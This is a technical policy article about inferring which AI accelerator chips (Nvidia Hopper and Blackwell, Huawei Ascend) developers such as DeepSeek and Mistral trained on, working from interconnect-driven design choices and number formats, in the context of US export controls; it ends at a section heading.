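# Inferring AI training hardware and total compute from a model's design

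## What the chips differ in, and what developers disclose

A large language model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to predict text. Training finds good values for those numbers and can keep thousands of specialised processors busy for weeks. Many developers publish the finished model without disclosing which processors they trained it on or how many they have. An outsider can still try to infer the hardware from the design, including how the developer split the model across processors, which number formats it uses, how large it is and how long it trained.

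Knowing what hardware a model was trained on matters mainly for export policy. The US government restricts sales of advanced AI processors to China, and it is hard to judge whether the restrictions work without knowing which processors Chinese developers use for training.

These processors are called accelerators, or simply chips. The ones that matter most here are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend series. Chips differ, and engineers fit their models to the chips they have, so a design choice that makes sense on one chip and would be odd on another is a clue to which chip was used. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), who work at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, explain how they shaped the V3 model around the strengths and limits of one Nvidia chip, the H800.

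### Four properties and the number formats

A chip's arithmetic rate is the number of additions and multiplications it can perform each second. Each of these is a floating-point operation (FLOP), and one TFLOP/s is a trillion per second. Training consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, so this rate usually determines how fast training runs.

Memory size limits how much of a model one chip can hold. A model with 10 billion parameters at two bytes each fills 20 GB, and training needs memory for much more than the parameters.

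Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip moves data between its memory and its arithmetic units. It matters more for running a finished model (inference) than for training one, because the chip has to read parameters from memory again for each new token (a word or piece of a word). In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Blablová and Rahman (2025) stress the importance of memory bandwidth for long inputs and outputs.

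Two kinds of links carry data between chips. A fast scale-up link, such as Nvidia's NVLink, connects the chips in one server or rack. A slower scale-out network, such as InfiniBand, connects the servers or racks to each other.

Chips also differ in the number formats they can compute in. A format sets how many bits store each number and how the chip uses those bits. BF16 has 16 bits, FP8 has eight and FP4 has four. Using fewer bits makes arithmetic faster and takes less memory, but rounding errors are larger. The think tank Institute for Progress explains in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) that Nvidia's Hopper generation computes in formats down to FP8, while its successor, Blackwell, goes down to FP4. Hopper chips include the H100, H800, H200 and H20, and Blackwell chips include the B200, B300, GB200 and GB300.

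Figures on chip specification sheets often need adjusting before use. Nvidia's headline arithmetic rates mostly assume sparsity, in which the chip skips zeros, but ordinary training gets no benefit from it. The usable ("dense") rate is half the headline rate, so the 3,958 TFLOP/s in FP8 that Nvidia lists for the H100 becomes 1,979. Link speeds add both directions, so 900 GB/s means 450 GB/s each way. Blackwell figures often cover several chips. Nvidia lists 1,440 GB of memory for eight B200s, which is 180 GB per chip, and the GB200 "superchip" holds two Blackwell chips, so its figures need halving too. The resulting dense rates per GB200 chip match those from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm.

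| Chip | Peak dense arithmetic at 16 / 8 / 4 bits (TFLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Scale-up link, both directions (GB/s) | Chips on one scale-up link | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 / 1,979 / none | 80 | 3.35 | 900 | 8 | Nvidia |
| H800 | 989 / 1,979 / none | 80 | 3.35 | 400 | 8 | Zhao and colleagues |
| H20 | 148 / 296 / none | 96* | 4.0* | 900* | 8 | IFP |
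| H200 | 989 / 1,979 / none | 141 | 4.8 | 900 | 8 | Nvidia |
| B200 | 2,250 / 4,500 / 9,000 | 180 | 8 | 1,800 | 8 | Nvidia |
| GB200 (per chip) | 2,500 / 5,000 / 10,000 | 186 | 8 | 1,800 | 72 | Nvidia |
| Ascend 910C | 752 / about 1,500 / none | 128 | 3.2 | 540 | up to 384 | Blablová and Rahman |

Some cells are less certain than others. Zhao and colleagues describe the H800 as similar to the H100 except for its links and its 64-bit arithmetic, so the rest of its row repeats the H100's figures. AI training does not need 64-bit arithmetic. The starred H20 figures come from the trade press. The 910C's 8-bit rate is derived from IFP's estimate that the H200 has about 32% more processing power than the 910C. That rate is for integers (INT8) because the 910C has no FP8 arithmetic.

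The H100, H800 and H200 have identical arithmetic, so evidence that a developer trained in FP8 on Hopper chips does not show which of the three it used. The H800 differs from the H100 only in its links, and the H200 differs from the H100 only in its memory. The table will also become outdated, because Nvidia is already bringing its next generation, Rubin, into full production. Nvidia gives Rubin a preliminary dense FP8 rate of 17,500 TFLOP/s, almost four times the B200's.

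### Which chips China could buy

US rules of October 2022 barred the H100 from China. To comply, Nvidia made the H800, which cut the NVLink speed from 900 to 400 GB/s. Rules of October 2023 then covered the H800 as well, and according to IFP, Nvidia no longer sold it in 2024. Its replacement, the H20, keeps fast links but has only 15% of the H100's arithmetic rate. Because the H800 has slower links and the H20 has slower arithmetic, a model designed around one should look different from a model designed around the other.

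In April 2025 the US Department of Commerce imposed a licence requirement on the H20, which froze orders, and in July Nvidia announced that it would receive licences to resume sales, as Blablová and Rahman recount. Chinese regulators later banned imports of the chip, ostensibly to promote domestic alternatives. The H200 could not be exported to China until December 2025, when Semafor reported that the Commerce Department would allow it. A month earlier the Trump administration had refused to let Nvidia sell China the B30A, a Blackwell chip that has about half the performance of the top model and is weaker than the B200 and GB200.

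According to Blablová and Rahman, Chinese companies that adopt Huawei's chips, including the 910C, risk American sanctions because US export controls effectively blacklist the use of Chinese AI chips anywhere in the world. Low production volume is a bigger obstacle. They cite reports that Huawei made 200,000 of the earlier 910B in 2024, while roughly a million Nvidia chips reached China legally that year.

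The export rules are a reason to start with low odds that a Chinese developer used a banned chip, but not to rule it out. Blablová and Rahman think it likely that smugglers brought in tens of thousands of high-performance Nvidia chips, and IFP notes that DeepSeek had access to Blackwell chips through cloud services. Release dates are much firmer evidence, since nobody can train on a chip before it exists.

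### How developers split training across chips

A large model does not fit on one chip, and one chip would take centuries to train it. Developers divide the work among many chips in four ways, usually combining several, and each requires sending different data between chips.

In data parallelism, each group of chips has its own copy of the model and its own share of the training text. After every step, the groups exchange and average their gradients, which are the corrections each group has computed for the parameters. For a model with 10 billion parameters, the gradients take up about 20 GB at two bytes each. A slower network is often fast enough, though, because the exchange happens only once per step and the chips can send much of the data while they compute.

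Pipeline parallelism cuts the model by depth. A language model is a stack of layers, and one chip might hold layers 1 to 10 while the next holds 11 to 20. Only the activations, the intermediate results for each token at the cut, must pass between the chips.

Tensor parallelism splits individual layers across chips. Each chip computes part of the same multiplication, and the chips have to combine their parts before the model can continue. In the usual scheme, they combine them twice per layer in the forward pass and twice per layer in the backward pass.

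The difference can be roughly estimated for a model with DeepSeek-V3's dimensions, which has 61 layers and represents each token by about 7,000 numbers, or 14 KB in BF16. Eight pipeline stages have seven cuts between them, and each token crosses every cut once forward and once backward, which makes 14 transfers totaling about 200 KB. Tensor parallelism in every layer would require 244 exchanges per token, totaling about 3.4 MB, and the chips would often have to wait for them. This is why developers normally keep tensor parallelism on the scale-up link.

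Expert parallelism exists only for mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. The total number of parameters determines how much memory such a model needs, while the number used to process each token, called the active parameters, largely determines the amount of arithmetic. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but only 37 billion active ones, because the router in a typical layer sends each token to eight of 256 experts, plus one that every token uses. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training it takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose 405 billion parameters are all active.

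Under expert parallelism, different chips hold different experts, so the chips must send each token to its experts and return the results. DeepSeek sends a token out in FP8, at about 7 KB per expert, and returns the result in BF16, at about 14 KB. If a token's eight experts sit on eight other chips, the traffic is about 168 KB per token in each mixture-of-experts layer, on the forward pass alone. Any chip may need to exchange data with any other at any moment, a pattern called all-to-all, which is demanding for a cluster with slow links.

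### Chip type, training compute and compute stock

Public arguments about a developer's hardware tend to mix up three quantities.

Chip type is the model number, such as H800. Training compute is the total number of operations in one training run. Compute stock is every chip, owned or rented, that the developer can use at a given time for any purpose, such as training, experiments or serving customers.

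The total compute of a training run does not determine which type of chip was used or how many. An H100 has a peak of 989 TFLOP/s in BF16, but real runs reach only a fraction of the peak, called the utilization. At 40% utilization, one H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second, so a run of 10^24 operations takes about 29,000 chip-days. That could be 1,000 H100s for 29 days or 4,000 for just over a week. A smaller number of B200s could do the same work in the same time.

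Inferring a developer's total stock of chips from a single training run is even harder. By IFP's figures, xAI's Colossus fleet in June 2025 held 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200s. A model that xAI had trained entirely on H100s would provide no evidence of the GB200s. Similarly, DeepSeek says it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, an account that came under dispute in 2025. That figure covers only the chips used in one run, so it should not be read as DeepSeek's whole stock.

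### What developers say about their hardware

The largest survey of hardware disclosure comes from Hugging Face, the platform where most developers of open models publish them. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) examined the platform's roughly 4,000 most-downloaded models as of early May 2026. The researchers found signals of Nvidia hardware in 1,581 of 3,876 models (41%) and could recover no hardware signal for more than 40%. That leaves less than a fifth for all other chip makers combined.

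Their classifier checks up to three sources for each model: the model card (the description page on Hugging Face) and, where they exist, the linked research paper and the GitHub code repository. It searches each source for words that point to a chip maker, such as "libtpu" for Google, "mindspore" or "cann" for Huawei, and "cuda" or "nvidia-smi" for Nvidia. It can stop as soon as it finds a strong signal. It passes weaker signals to a language model, which must make a judgement.

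Counting "cuda" as strong evidence is a problem because the word also appears in repositories for reasons unrelated to training. CUDA is Nvidia's programming platform, and developers write sample code for their users, most of whom run models on Nvidia chips. PyTorch, the most common software library for such models, even uses "cuda" as the device name for AMD chips. Google trained Gemma 2 on TPUs and reports this in the model card, yet the card's sample code moves the user's input to "cuda".

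The likelihood ratio measures how weak such a clue is, by dividing the probability of an observation under one hypothesis by its probability under another. Suppose (the percentages are invented) that "cuda" appears in 90% of repositories for models trained on Nvidia chips and in 75% of those for models trained on anything else. The ratio is 0.90 / 0.75 = 1.2, which would raise a 50% probability that a model was trained on Nvidia chips to about 55%. Now suppose a technical report names the H800 as the training chip. Perhaps 30% of developers who trained on H800s would state that, and 0.3% of the others would do so by mistake or to deceive. The ratio is then 100, which would raise a 50% probability that the model was trained on H800s to about 99%.

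So the 41% is best read as the share of popular models with some connection to Nvidia, and the share with no usable evidence about *training* is probably well above 40%. Words that point to Huawei are weak evidence about training for the same reason. Blablová and Rahman report that many Chinese teams run finished models on Ascend chips and save their Nvidia chips for training, partly because Huawei's software is less stable. Ascend code in a repository is therefore evidence mainly about which chips the developer expects the finished model to run on.

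Even with this generous method, Ríos and colleagues found only one notable laboratory, Zhipu AI, whose own documentation reports training on Ascend. Disclosure is no better for closed models. Epoch AI's database of notable models lists training hardware for 38% of the closed ones, including cases where Epoch learned it from sources other than the developer. Anthropic and OpenAI have public links to Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips, but neither discloses which chips it used to train each model.

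*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, October 2026) is a smaller study with stricter requirements and more careful checks. It scored 41 releases from 17 model families on 24 criteria for pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from bulk text. A language model made the first pass, and both authors then checked every decision against the documents. To meet the hardware criterion, a developer must give both the type and the number of chips for the specific model. Nineteen of the 41 releases met it, including only nine of the 27 whose developers released weights but little of the data or code behind them.

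Even fewer models, two of 41, meet the criterion for disclosing training compute. This understates how many developers publish a useful figure, because the criterion also requires them to explain how they measured or estimated the total. Llama 3.1 fails because Meta states a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 operations without giving a method, though the number would still be useful to an outsider. The sample has the opposite bias, towards well-documented models, because Islam and Zaman normally required an official technical report before including a model.

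DeepSeek's disclosure got worse over time. It met the hardware criterion for V3 but not for V3.2 or V4-Flash, the member of its newest family that Islam and Zaman scored. Its overall score fell from 6 of 24 for its early models to 5, 4 and 3 for later ones. This does not prove concealment, because Islam and Zaman credit an earlier disclosure to a later model only if the developer states that it still applies. A company that changed nothing but did not repeat its disclosure would also lose the point. Either way, outsiders can test inference methods against DeepSeek's stated answer for V3 but have no such answer for V4.

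An outsider can usually inspect four things for an open-weight model, including its technical report and configuration file. The technical report is the most informative, since it may describe the kinds of parallelism, the number formats and the amount of training text even if the developer doesn't name the chip. The configuration file lists the settings that software needs to load the model, including the number of layers, their width, the number of experts, how many experts process each token, and often the number format. Errors in it are unlikely because they would stop the model from running. However, the file describes the released model, which a developer can convert to another number format after training.

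The published code is mostly for inference and has the weakness that "cuda" illustrates, but some developers also publish the low-level routines they wrote for training, which can depend on features of a particular chip. The weights show the model's exact size and the formats they are stored in, and they may also contain numerical traces of the machine that randomly initialized them. Nearly all of this is missing for a closed model, so outsiders must rely on what the developer chooses to disclose.

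## Reading the links between chips from how the model divides its work

Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputers, points out that developers set many critical parameters of a model, such as the number of experts, to suit the GPUs they will train on. The links between chips are a good place to start inferring the hardware from those parameters, because expert parallelism puts so much traffic on them. DeepSeek-V3 is a good test case because its chip is known.

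### How V3's design fits the H800

DeepSeek trained V3 on servers with eight H800s each. Inside a server, NVLink has a bandwidth of 200 GB/s in each direction, of which about 160 GB/s is achievable, according to Zhao and colleagues. Between servers, each chip has its own InfiniBand card with a bandwidth of 50 GB/s each way, or about 40 GB/s in practice. NVLink is about four times as fast as InfiniBand, and most of V3's communication design either moves traffic from InfiniBand to NVLink or keeps the chips busy while InfiniBand transfers finish.

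One such measure limits how many servers a token can go to. DeepSeek divides the 256 experts in each layer into eight groups of 32 and puts each group on its own server. The router picks eight experts for each token, on at most four servers. If sending one token over InfiniBand takes time t, sending it to experts on eight servers would take 8t. When several of the experts share a server, the sender transmits only one copy to that server, and the receiving chip passes it on to the others over NVLink. The InfiniBand time is therefore Mt, where M is the number of servers, and the limit keeps it to at most 4t.

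The limit typically saves less traffic than the drop from 8t to 4t suggests. If the router picked experts at random, a token's eight experts would sit on about 5.3 different servers on average, so the limit would save a quarter to a third of the traffic.

By a rough calculation, the remaining traffic still takes more than a third of the time available for each token. DeepSeek needed 180,000 H800-hours to train V3 on each trillion tokens, or about 0.65 milliseconds of one chip's time per token. Sending a token to a server and returning the result takes about 21.5 KB, so four servers require 86 KB per layer. V3 has 58 mixture-of-experts layers, and if the backward pass sends as much as the forward pass, the total is about 10 MB per token. InfiniBand carries this in 0.25 milliseconds at 40 GB/s, which is 38% of the 0.65 milliseconds. Without the four-server limit, a token whose experts sat on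 eight servers would need 0.5 milliseconds, or 77%.

If the chips sat idle during those 0.25 milliseconds, training would take over a third longer. DeepSeek avoids this with a schedule called DualPipe. In pipeline parallelism, chips work through each batch of text in small portions. DualPipe feeds portions into the pipeline from both ends, so a chip usually has one portion in its forward pass and another in its backward pass. While one portion's tokens travel between servers, the chip computes attention or expert layers for the other. DeepSeek reports that nearly all expert traffic overlaps with computation this way. DualPipe also shortens the idle periods in the pipeline and evens out memory use across chips, so a developer might want it even with faster links.

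On the H800, the chip's own processor cores, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors, have to pass tokens between InfiniBand and NVLink. They also add up the results from different experts and convert number formats. DeepSeek used up to 20 of the chip's 132 cores (15%) for this communication work during training. Zhao and colleagues ask chip makers to add dedicated hardware for these tasks. When DeepSeek runs the finished model for users, the network cards carry all the expert traffic, which frees the cores for arithmetic.

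DeepSeek also avoided tensor parallelism during training, the choice that most directly addresses the H800's reduced NVLink speed. Splitting every layer across eight chips would require 244 exchanges per token. Each chip would send about 6 MB per token over NVLink, because combining eight partial results takes nearly two transfers per exchange. At 160 GB/s, these transfers would increase training time by up to 47% if none of them overlapped with arithmetic. On H100s, the increase would be about 21%, assuming they also reach 80% of their nominal link speed. Avoiding tensor parallelism is therefore more attractive on an H800, but it also saves time on an H100.

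DeepSeek may have trained without tensor parallelism for a reason other than slow NVLink. Developers also use tensor parallelism to fit a model into memory, and DeepSeek's engineers say careful memory savings made it unnecessary. Those savings would have the same effect on any chip.

Elaborate engineering around a link is easy to mistake for evidence that the link is unusually slow. In an early attempt to infer V3's network from its design, The Next Platform's *How Did DeepSeek Train Its AI Model On A Lot Less* (January 2025) described the 20 communication cores as V3's key innovation and strongly suspected that DeepSeek had only 100-gigabit InfiniBand, or possibly 200-gigabit. DeepSeek's network cards actually ran at 400 gigabits per second, the 50 GB/s above.

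### When arithmetic can hide communication

DeepSeek's engineers later published a simple condition for when communication costs no extra time. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on V3's successor, they call a chip's peak arithmetic rate C and its link speed B. A layer needs a certain number of operations, V_comp, and has to send a certain number of bytes, V_comm. The arithmetic takes V_comp/C seconds and the communication takes V_comm/B seconds. If the two run at the same time, the communication is free as long as it finishes first:

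V_comm/B ≤ V_comp/C, or equivalently C/B ≤ V_comp/V_comm.

The right-hand side depends only on the model. Suppose each token consists of h numbers and each expert has an internal width of d. An expert contains three tables of weights, each with h × d entries. Each entry requires one multiplication and one addition per token, so the expert performs 6hd operations per token. Sending the token to the expert takes h bytes in FP8 and returning the result takes 2h bytes in BF16, or 3h in total. Dividing 6hd by 3h gives 2d operations per byte, which depends only on the expert's width.

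The larger V4 model, V4-Pro, has experts of width 3,072, so the threshold is 6,144 operations per byte. At that threshold, each GB/s of link speed is enough to hide the communication for about 6.1 TFLOP/s of arithmetic. V3 and the smaller V4-Flash both have experts of width 2,048, which gives a threshold of 4,096.

The left-hand side depends only on the machine. The table below uses dense 8-bit peak rates and one-way link speeds. The InfiniBand rows assume one 50 GB/s card per chip. The Ascend 910C's link speed comes from Huawei's published figure for traffic between chips, which is 784 GB/s in both directions combined. The lower figure of 540 GB/s is for the connection between the two dies (pieces of silicon) inside a single 910C.

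| Chip and link | Peak 8-bit rate (TFLOP/s) | One-way link speed (GB/s) | C/B (operations per byte) | V3 and V4-Flash (4,096) | V4-Pro (6,144) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20, NVLink | 296 | 450 | 660 | pass | pass |
| Ascend 910C, scale-up link | about 1,500 | 392 | 3,800 | pass | pass |
| H100 or H200, NVLink | 1,979 | 450 | 4,400 | fail | pass |
| B200, NVLink | 4,500 | 900 | 5,000 | fail | pass |
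| GB200, NVLink | 5,000 | 900 | 5,600 | fail | pass |
| H20, InfiniBand | 296 | 50 | 5,900 | fail | pass |
| H800, NVLink | 1,979 | 200 | 9,900 | fail | fail |
| H100, H200 or H800, InfiniBand | 1,979 | 50 | 39,600 | fail | fail |

Taken at face value, the table suggests that DeepSeek did not train V4-Pro on H800s, but almost every other chip remains possible. Even Nvidia's H100 and Huawei's Ascend 910C have ratios within 15% of each other. The 910C's 8-bit rate is for integers, so a developer might prefer to train on it in 16 bits. Its peak would then be 752 TFLOP/s and its ratio about 1,900. If the developer also sent tokens in 16 bits, V4-Pro's threshold would fall to 4,608, and the 910C would still pass.

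An outsider who used the table to rule out chips would have wrongly excluded the H800, which DeepSeek used to train V3. The H800 falls short of V3's threshold by a factor of 2.4 over NVLink and almost 10 over InfiniBand.

Part of the problem is that C is a peak rate. No chip sustains its peak, and slower arithmetic leaves more time for communication. An H800 whose NVLink runs at 160 GB/s meets V4-Pro's threshold if its expert arithmetic runs below about half of peak, and V3's if it runs below a third.

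Limiting the number of servers each token is sent to also raises the threshold for InfiniBand. If a token's k experts are on M servers, they perform k × 6hd operations, but InfiniBand carries only M × 3h bytes, so its threshold becomes (k/M) × 2d. For V3, with eight experts on four servers, this is 8,192 instead of 4,096. The threshold for NVLink does not improve, because each token must still reach all eight experts.

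The condition was also derived for only the forward pass of an expert layer, so it leaves out a lot of arithmetic that can hide communication. A backward pass needs about twice as much arithmetic for a similar amount of traffic, which raises the average over a training step from 2d to 3d. For V4-Pro, 3d is 9,216, only 7% below the H800's NVLink ratio even at peak rates. DualPipe can also hide traffic behind attention, and in V3 attention and the other remaining parts account for about half of all arithmetic.

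With these corrections, the H800 comfortably passes the test for V3 over InfiniBand, where it had seemed to fail by a factor of almost 10. Training takes about 250 billion operations per token and sends about 10 MB over InfiniBand, or 25,000 operations per byte. At 0.65 milliseconds per token, each H800 averaged about 385 TFLOP/s, a fifth of its FP8 peak. Dividing that by InfiniBand's 40 GB/s gives 9,600 operations per byte, well below 25,000.

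DeepSeek's measurements for V4 are weak evidence about the training cluster. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that communication within a single expert layer took less time than arithmetic, so the machine DeepSeek measured meets the condition in practice, but the paper does not identify that machine. DeepSeek validated the method on both Nvidia and Huawei Ascend chips, and the speedups it reports, typically 1.5 to 1.73 times, are for running the finished model. A chip running a finished model often spends more time reading weights from memory than multiplying them, which makes communication easier to hide.

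We also can't assume that DeepSeek chose V4-Pro's expert width to match a particular chip. Its engineers present the formula as advice to chip makers, urging them to stop adding bandwidth once a design reaches the balance point. V4-Flash has narrower experts and fails the formula's test on the GB200 at peak rates. If DeepSeek had used the formula to fit expert widths to the GB200, it would presumably have fitted both models. Both models pass on the 910C. V4-Flash's experts are only just wide enough for that chip, but V3 already had experts of that width, and V4-Pro's are about 60% wider than the chip requires.

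The condition is still useful when a design misses it by a wide margin after these corrections. A model with very narrow experts, spread over many servers and trained without overlap, would train inefficiently on a cluster joined by InfiniBand, so an outsider could reasonably consider such a cluster less likely. Identifying the chip would usually require other evidence.

### Does V3's design make sense only on H800s?

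The best-known argument that infers V3's hardware from its design comes from the technology analyst Ben Thompson. In *DeepSeek FAQ*, published in his newsletter Stratechery in January 2025, he responded to a claim that DeepSeek secretly held 50,000 H100s. He argued that V3's design decisions "only make sense if you are constrained to the H800". With H100s, he thought, DeepSeek would probably have used a larger cluster and far fewer optimizations for bandwidth. His main example was the 20 communication cores. DeepSeek's engineers had to program them in PTX, a low-level instruction language for Nvidia chips that sits below CUDA, and Thompson considered this an "insane level of optimization" for anyone with better links.

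Thompson was right that the H800 shaped V3, as Zhao and colleagues confirmed a few months later. But his argument also depends on a stronger claim, that a developer with H100s would have been unlikely to make the same choices. If H100 owners would often have made them too, the likelihood ratio is close to one and the design is weak evidence of which chip DeepSeek used.

Most of V3's choices address problems that an H100 owner would also have faced. The H100 has the same arithmetic rate as the H800, and H100 clusters commonly use the same InfiniBand. *Breaking Routing And Inter-device Dependencies in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), for example, describes an H100 cluster with one 50 GB/s card per chip, as in DeepSeek's servers. On such a cluster, V3's expert traffic would still take 0.25 of every 0.65 milliseconds, and DualPipe would be just as useful for hiding it. Like the H800, the H100 has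 132 cores and no dedicated hardware for passing data between links. PTX runs on both chips, so its use is evidence of Nvidia hardware but not of the H800 in particular.

The limit on servers per token is, if anything, more useful on an H100. Sending a token over an H800's NVLink takes about a quarter of the time t that InfiniBand takes, so delivering it to eight experts takes up to 2t. Both links work at once, so restricting tokens to fewer than two servers would save no time, as NVLink would become the bottleneck. An H100's NVLink is about nine times as fast as InfiniBand and takes only 0.9t for the same deliveries. Tightening the limit to one server could therefore save time on an H100, although restricting the router that much might hurt the model's quality.

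That leaves tensor parallelism, which does slow training less on an H100. I expect H100 owners to use it more often, so its absence is evidence for the H800, but only modest evidence, because DeepSeek's memory savings made tensor parallelism unnecessary.

Thompson's remark about a larger cluster concerns a different constraint, the number of chips. A developer that can buy as many chips as it wants may prefer buying more to having its engineers spend months on low-level programming. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, V3's final run cost about $5.6 million, so an optimization that saved 10% would be worth about $560,000 on that run, with further savings on later runs. This is a reasonable argument that DeepSeek was short of chips, but it doesn't help identify the chip type, because a developer with 2,000 H100s has much the same reason to economize as one with 2,000 H800s.

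H100 owners have since used DeepSeek's communication software. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes how an outside team reproduced DeepSeek's system for serving its models on 96 H100s, including all the functions of DeepEP, DeepSeek's library for expert traffic. Each eight-chip server processed 52,300 input tokens or generated 22,300 output tokens per second, close to DeepSeek's own results. However, the team was serving an existing model, so its work cannot show what an H100 owner would have designed from scratch.

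Mistral Large 3 comes closer to showing that. Its French developer, Mistral AI, faced no American ban on buying fast Nvidia chips. *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) reports that the company trained the model from scratch on 3,000 H200s, which have full-speed NVLink. Nvidia also reports that Mistral used Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200. Sebastian Raschka, who compares the architectures of open models, found that Mistral Large 3 has the same architecture as V3, except that it has half as many experts, each twice as large.

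The change in expert size makes little difference to the network. Mistral's router sends each token to four of 128 experts, according to *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* from the cloud provider Vultr, and the model directory ApX gives the experts' width as 4,096. Four experts can sit on at most four servers, the same maximum that DeepSeek set for V3. The threshold 2d is 8,192, which matches V3's threshold over InfiniBand with its four-server limit. Mistral had unrestricted NVLink, yet it chose a model that puts about the same load on the network as V3 does.

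Mistral's choice is strong evidence against the claim that V3's architecture makes sense only on H800s. It is weaker evidence about how often an H200 owner would have chosen that architecture independently, because Mistral released its model a year after V3 and could copy a design that already worked. Mistral has not published a technical report describing how it split the training across chips, so outsiders cannot tell whether it used anything like DualPipe or reserved cores for communication. Mistral may also have chosen wider experts for reasons unrelated to training. Raschka notes that coarser experts help a finished model run faster, and that Arcee AI made a similar change in its Trinity Large model.

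The clue is also weaker for later models that copy a design. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 uses a scaled-up version of V3's architecture, and Zhipu AI's GLM-5 adopted V3's compressed form of attention. Once a design is public and widely supported, a developer using almost any hardware can choose it for convenience.

DeepSeek dropped the limit on servers per token in V4. If the limit made sense only on H800s, its removal would suggest that DeepSeek had moved to different chips. The limit would be less useful on a rack of GB200s, where NVLink joins 72 chips instead of eight. Zhao and colleagues calculate that, when serving V3, sending tokens to their experts and back takes 121 microseconds per layer over InfiniBand and could take under 7 on a GB200 rack.

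However, DeepSeek could also have dropped the limit and still used its old cluster. V4-Pro sends each token to six experts instead of eight, so it would send at most six copies over InfiniBand, compared with V3's four. Over 61 layers, forward and backward, six copies add up to about 16 MB per token, which takes 0.39 milliseconds to send at 40 GB/s. V4-Pro also has a third more active parameters, so the arithmetic for each token would take about 0.86 milliseconds at V3's rate. InfiniBand would be busy 46% of the time, compared with 38% for V3, and a good schedule could still hide that communication behind the arithmetic.

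*DeepSeek-V4* credits a redesigned parallelism strategy with maintaining efficiency but doesn't give the chip type or server layout. DeepSeek kept DualPipe and adjusted it for extra traffic between pipeline stages, which would make sense on old or new hardware. V4-Pro has 384 experts, the same as the number of chips in Huawei's largest 910C system, but 384 also divides evenly among 8, 64 or 128 chips, and V4-Flash has 256 experts. Removing the limit slightly favors machines with large scale-up links, but it is compatible with every chip proposed in the dispute over V4's hardware.

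## Reading the chip generation from number formats

Number formats can be a better clue to the chip generation than communication patterns. The communication patterns of V3 and V4 fit many chips because a developer can often keep a chip computing while data crosses a slow link. But a chip either has circuits for multiplying in a given format (native support) or has to convert the numbers to a format it supports and multiply at that format's speed. An H100 that converts 4-bit numbers to FP8 still peaks at 1,979 TFLOP/s, while a B200's peak doubles from 4,500 TFLOP/s at 8 bits to 9,000 at 4 bits.

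Training in a low-precision format that the chip doesn't support natively would bring larger rounding errors without faster arithmetic. So if a developer reports pretraining a model with FP8 arithmetic, its chips almost certainly had FP8 circuits. But a model trained in an older format may have been trained on newer chips, because they still support the older formats. For example, LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* (2026) describes an outside team training V4-Flash further with BF16 arithmetic on 32 GB300s, which have 4-bit circuits.

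### Which chips support which formats

The usual FP4 number has one bit for the sign, two for the exponent and one for the fraction. It can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these. Most weights in a language model are far smaller than 0.5, so the chip multiplies every weight in a group by the same number, called a scale.

The 4-bit formats differ mainly in their scales. MXFP4 is part of an open industry standard for "microscaling" formats and has one 8-bit scale for every 32 weights, which brings the total to 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits per weight. The scale uses the UE8M0 format, which has eight exponent bits but no sign or fraction bits, so each scale must be a power of two. NVFP4, Nvidia's own format, has one 8-bit scale for every 16 weights, or 4.5 bits per weight. Its scales are FP8 numbers, which can lie between powers of two, and it adds another scale for the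 whole table of weights. These differences make it more accurate than MXFP4. MXFP8 uses the same groups and scales as MXFP4 but has 8-bit numbers.

| Chips | FP8 | MXFP8 | MXFP4 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper | yes | no | no | no |
| Nvidia Blackwell | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | no | no | no | no |
| Huawei Ascend 950 series | yes | yes | yes | no |

All four support BF16. The 950 series is Huawei's first with FP8 and FP4, according to a Tom's Hardware comparison of Ascend chips. In the September 2025 Huawei keynote *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025) gave its peak rates as 1,000 TFLOP/s in FP8 and 2,000 in MXFP4. Huawei planned to release the 950PR, for processing prompts, in the first quarter of 2026 and the 950DT, for training and generating text, in the fourth.

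A model trained with native MXFP4 arithmetic could therefore have been trained on either Blackwell or Ascend 950 chips, but NVFP4 arithmetic would point to Nvidia. The 950 series also supports Huawei's own 8-bit format, HiF8, and the Ascend 960, planned for late 2027, adds the 4-bit HiF4. A developer that reported training in either Huawei format would almost certainly be using Huawei chips.

### Four things "FP4" can describe

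When people call a model "FP4" or "FP8", they may be referring to any of four things:

- **Training arithmetic** is the format in which the chips multiply numbers during training.
- **Stored weights** are the numbers in the files that the developer publishes.
- **The key-value cache** is the memory a running model keeps of the text it has already processed. Its format can differ from that of the weights.
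- **Converted weights** began in one format during pretraining and ended up in another. The developer may convert them during post-training, the shorter phase that turns a text predictor into an assistant, or another company may convert them after release.

Only the number format used for training arithmetic is direct evidence about the training chip. The other uses mostly save memory, and a chip can store numbers in a format it cannot multiply.

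For example, the four weights 0.031, −0.009, 0.094 and 0.050 might belong to a group with a scale of 1/64. Dividing them by the scale gives about 1.98, −0.58, 6.02 and 3.2, and the nearest FP4 values are 2, −0.5, 6 and 3. These take up 16 bits, compared with 64 in BF16, plus a small share of the bits that store the group's scale. An H100 reads the 4-bit values from memory and multiplies them by 1/64 to get 0.03125, −0.0078125, 0.09375 and 0.046875, all of which BF16 can represent exactly. It then multiplies them by the activations in BF16, at the same speed as if the weights had been stored in BF16. Rounding changes the weights slightly and the conversion takes a little extra work, but reading the weights from memory takes only about a quarter as long.

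### OpenAI's gpt-oss: 4-bit weights from H100s

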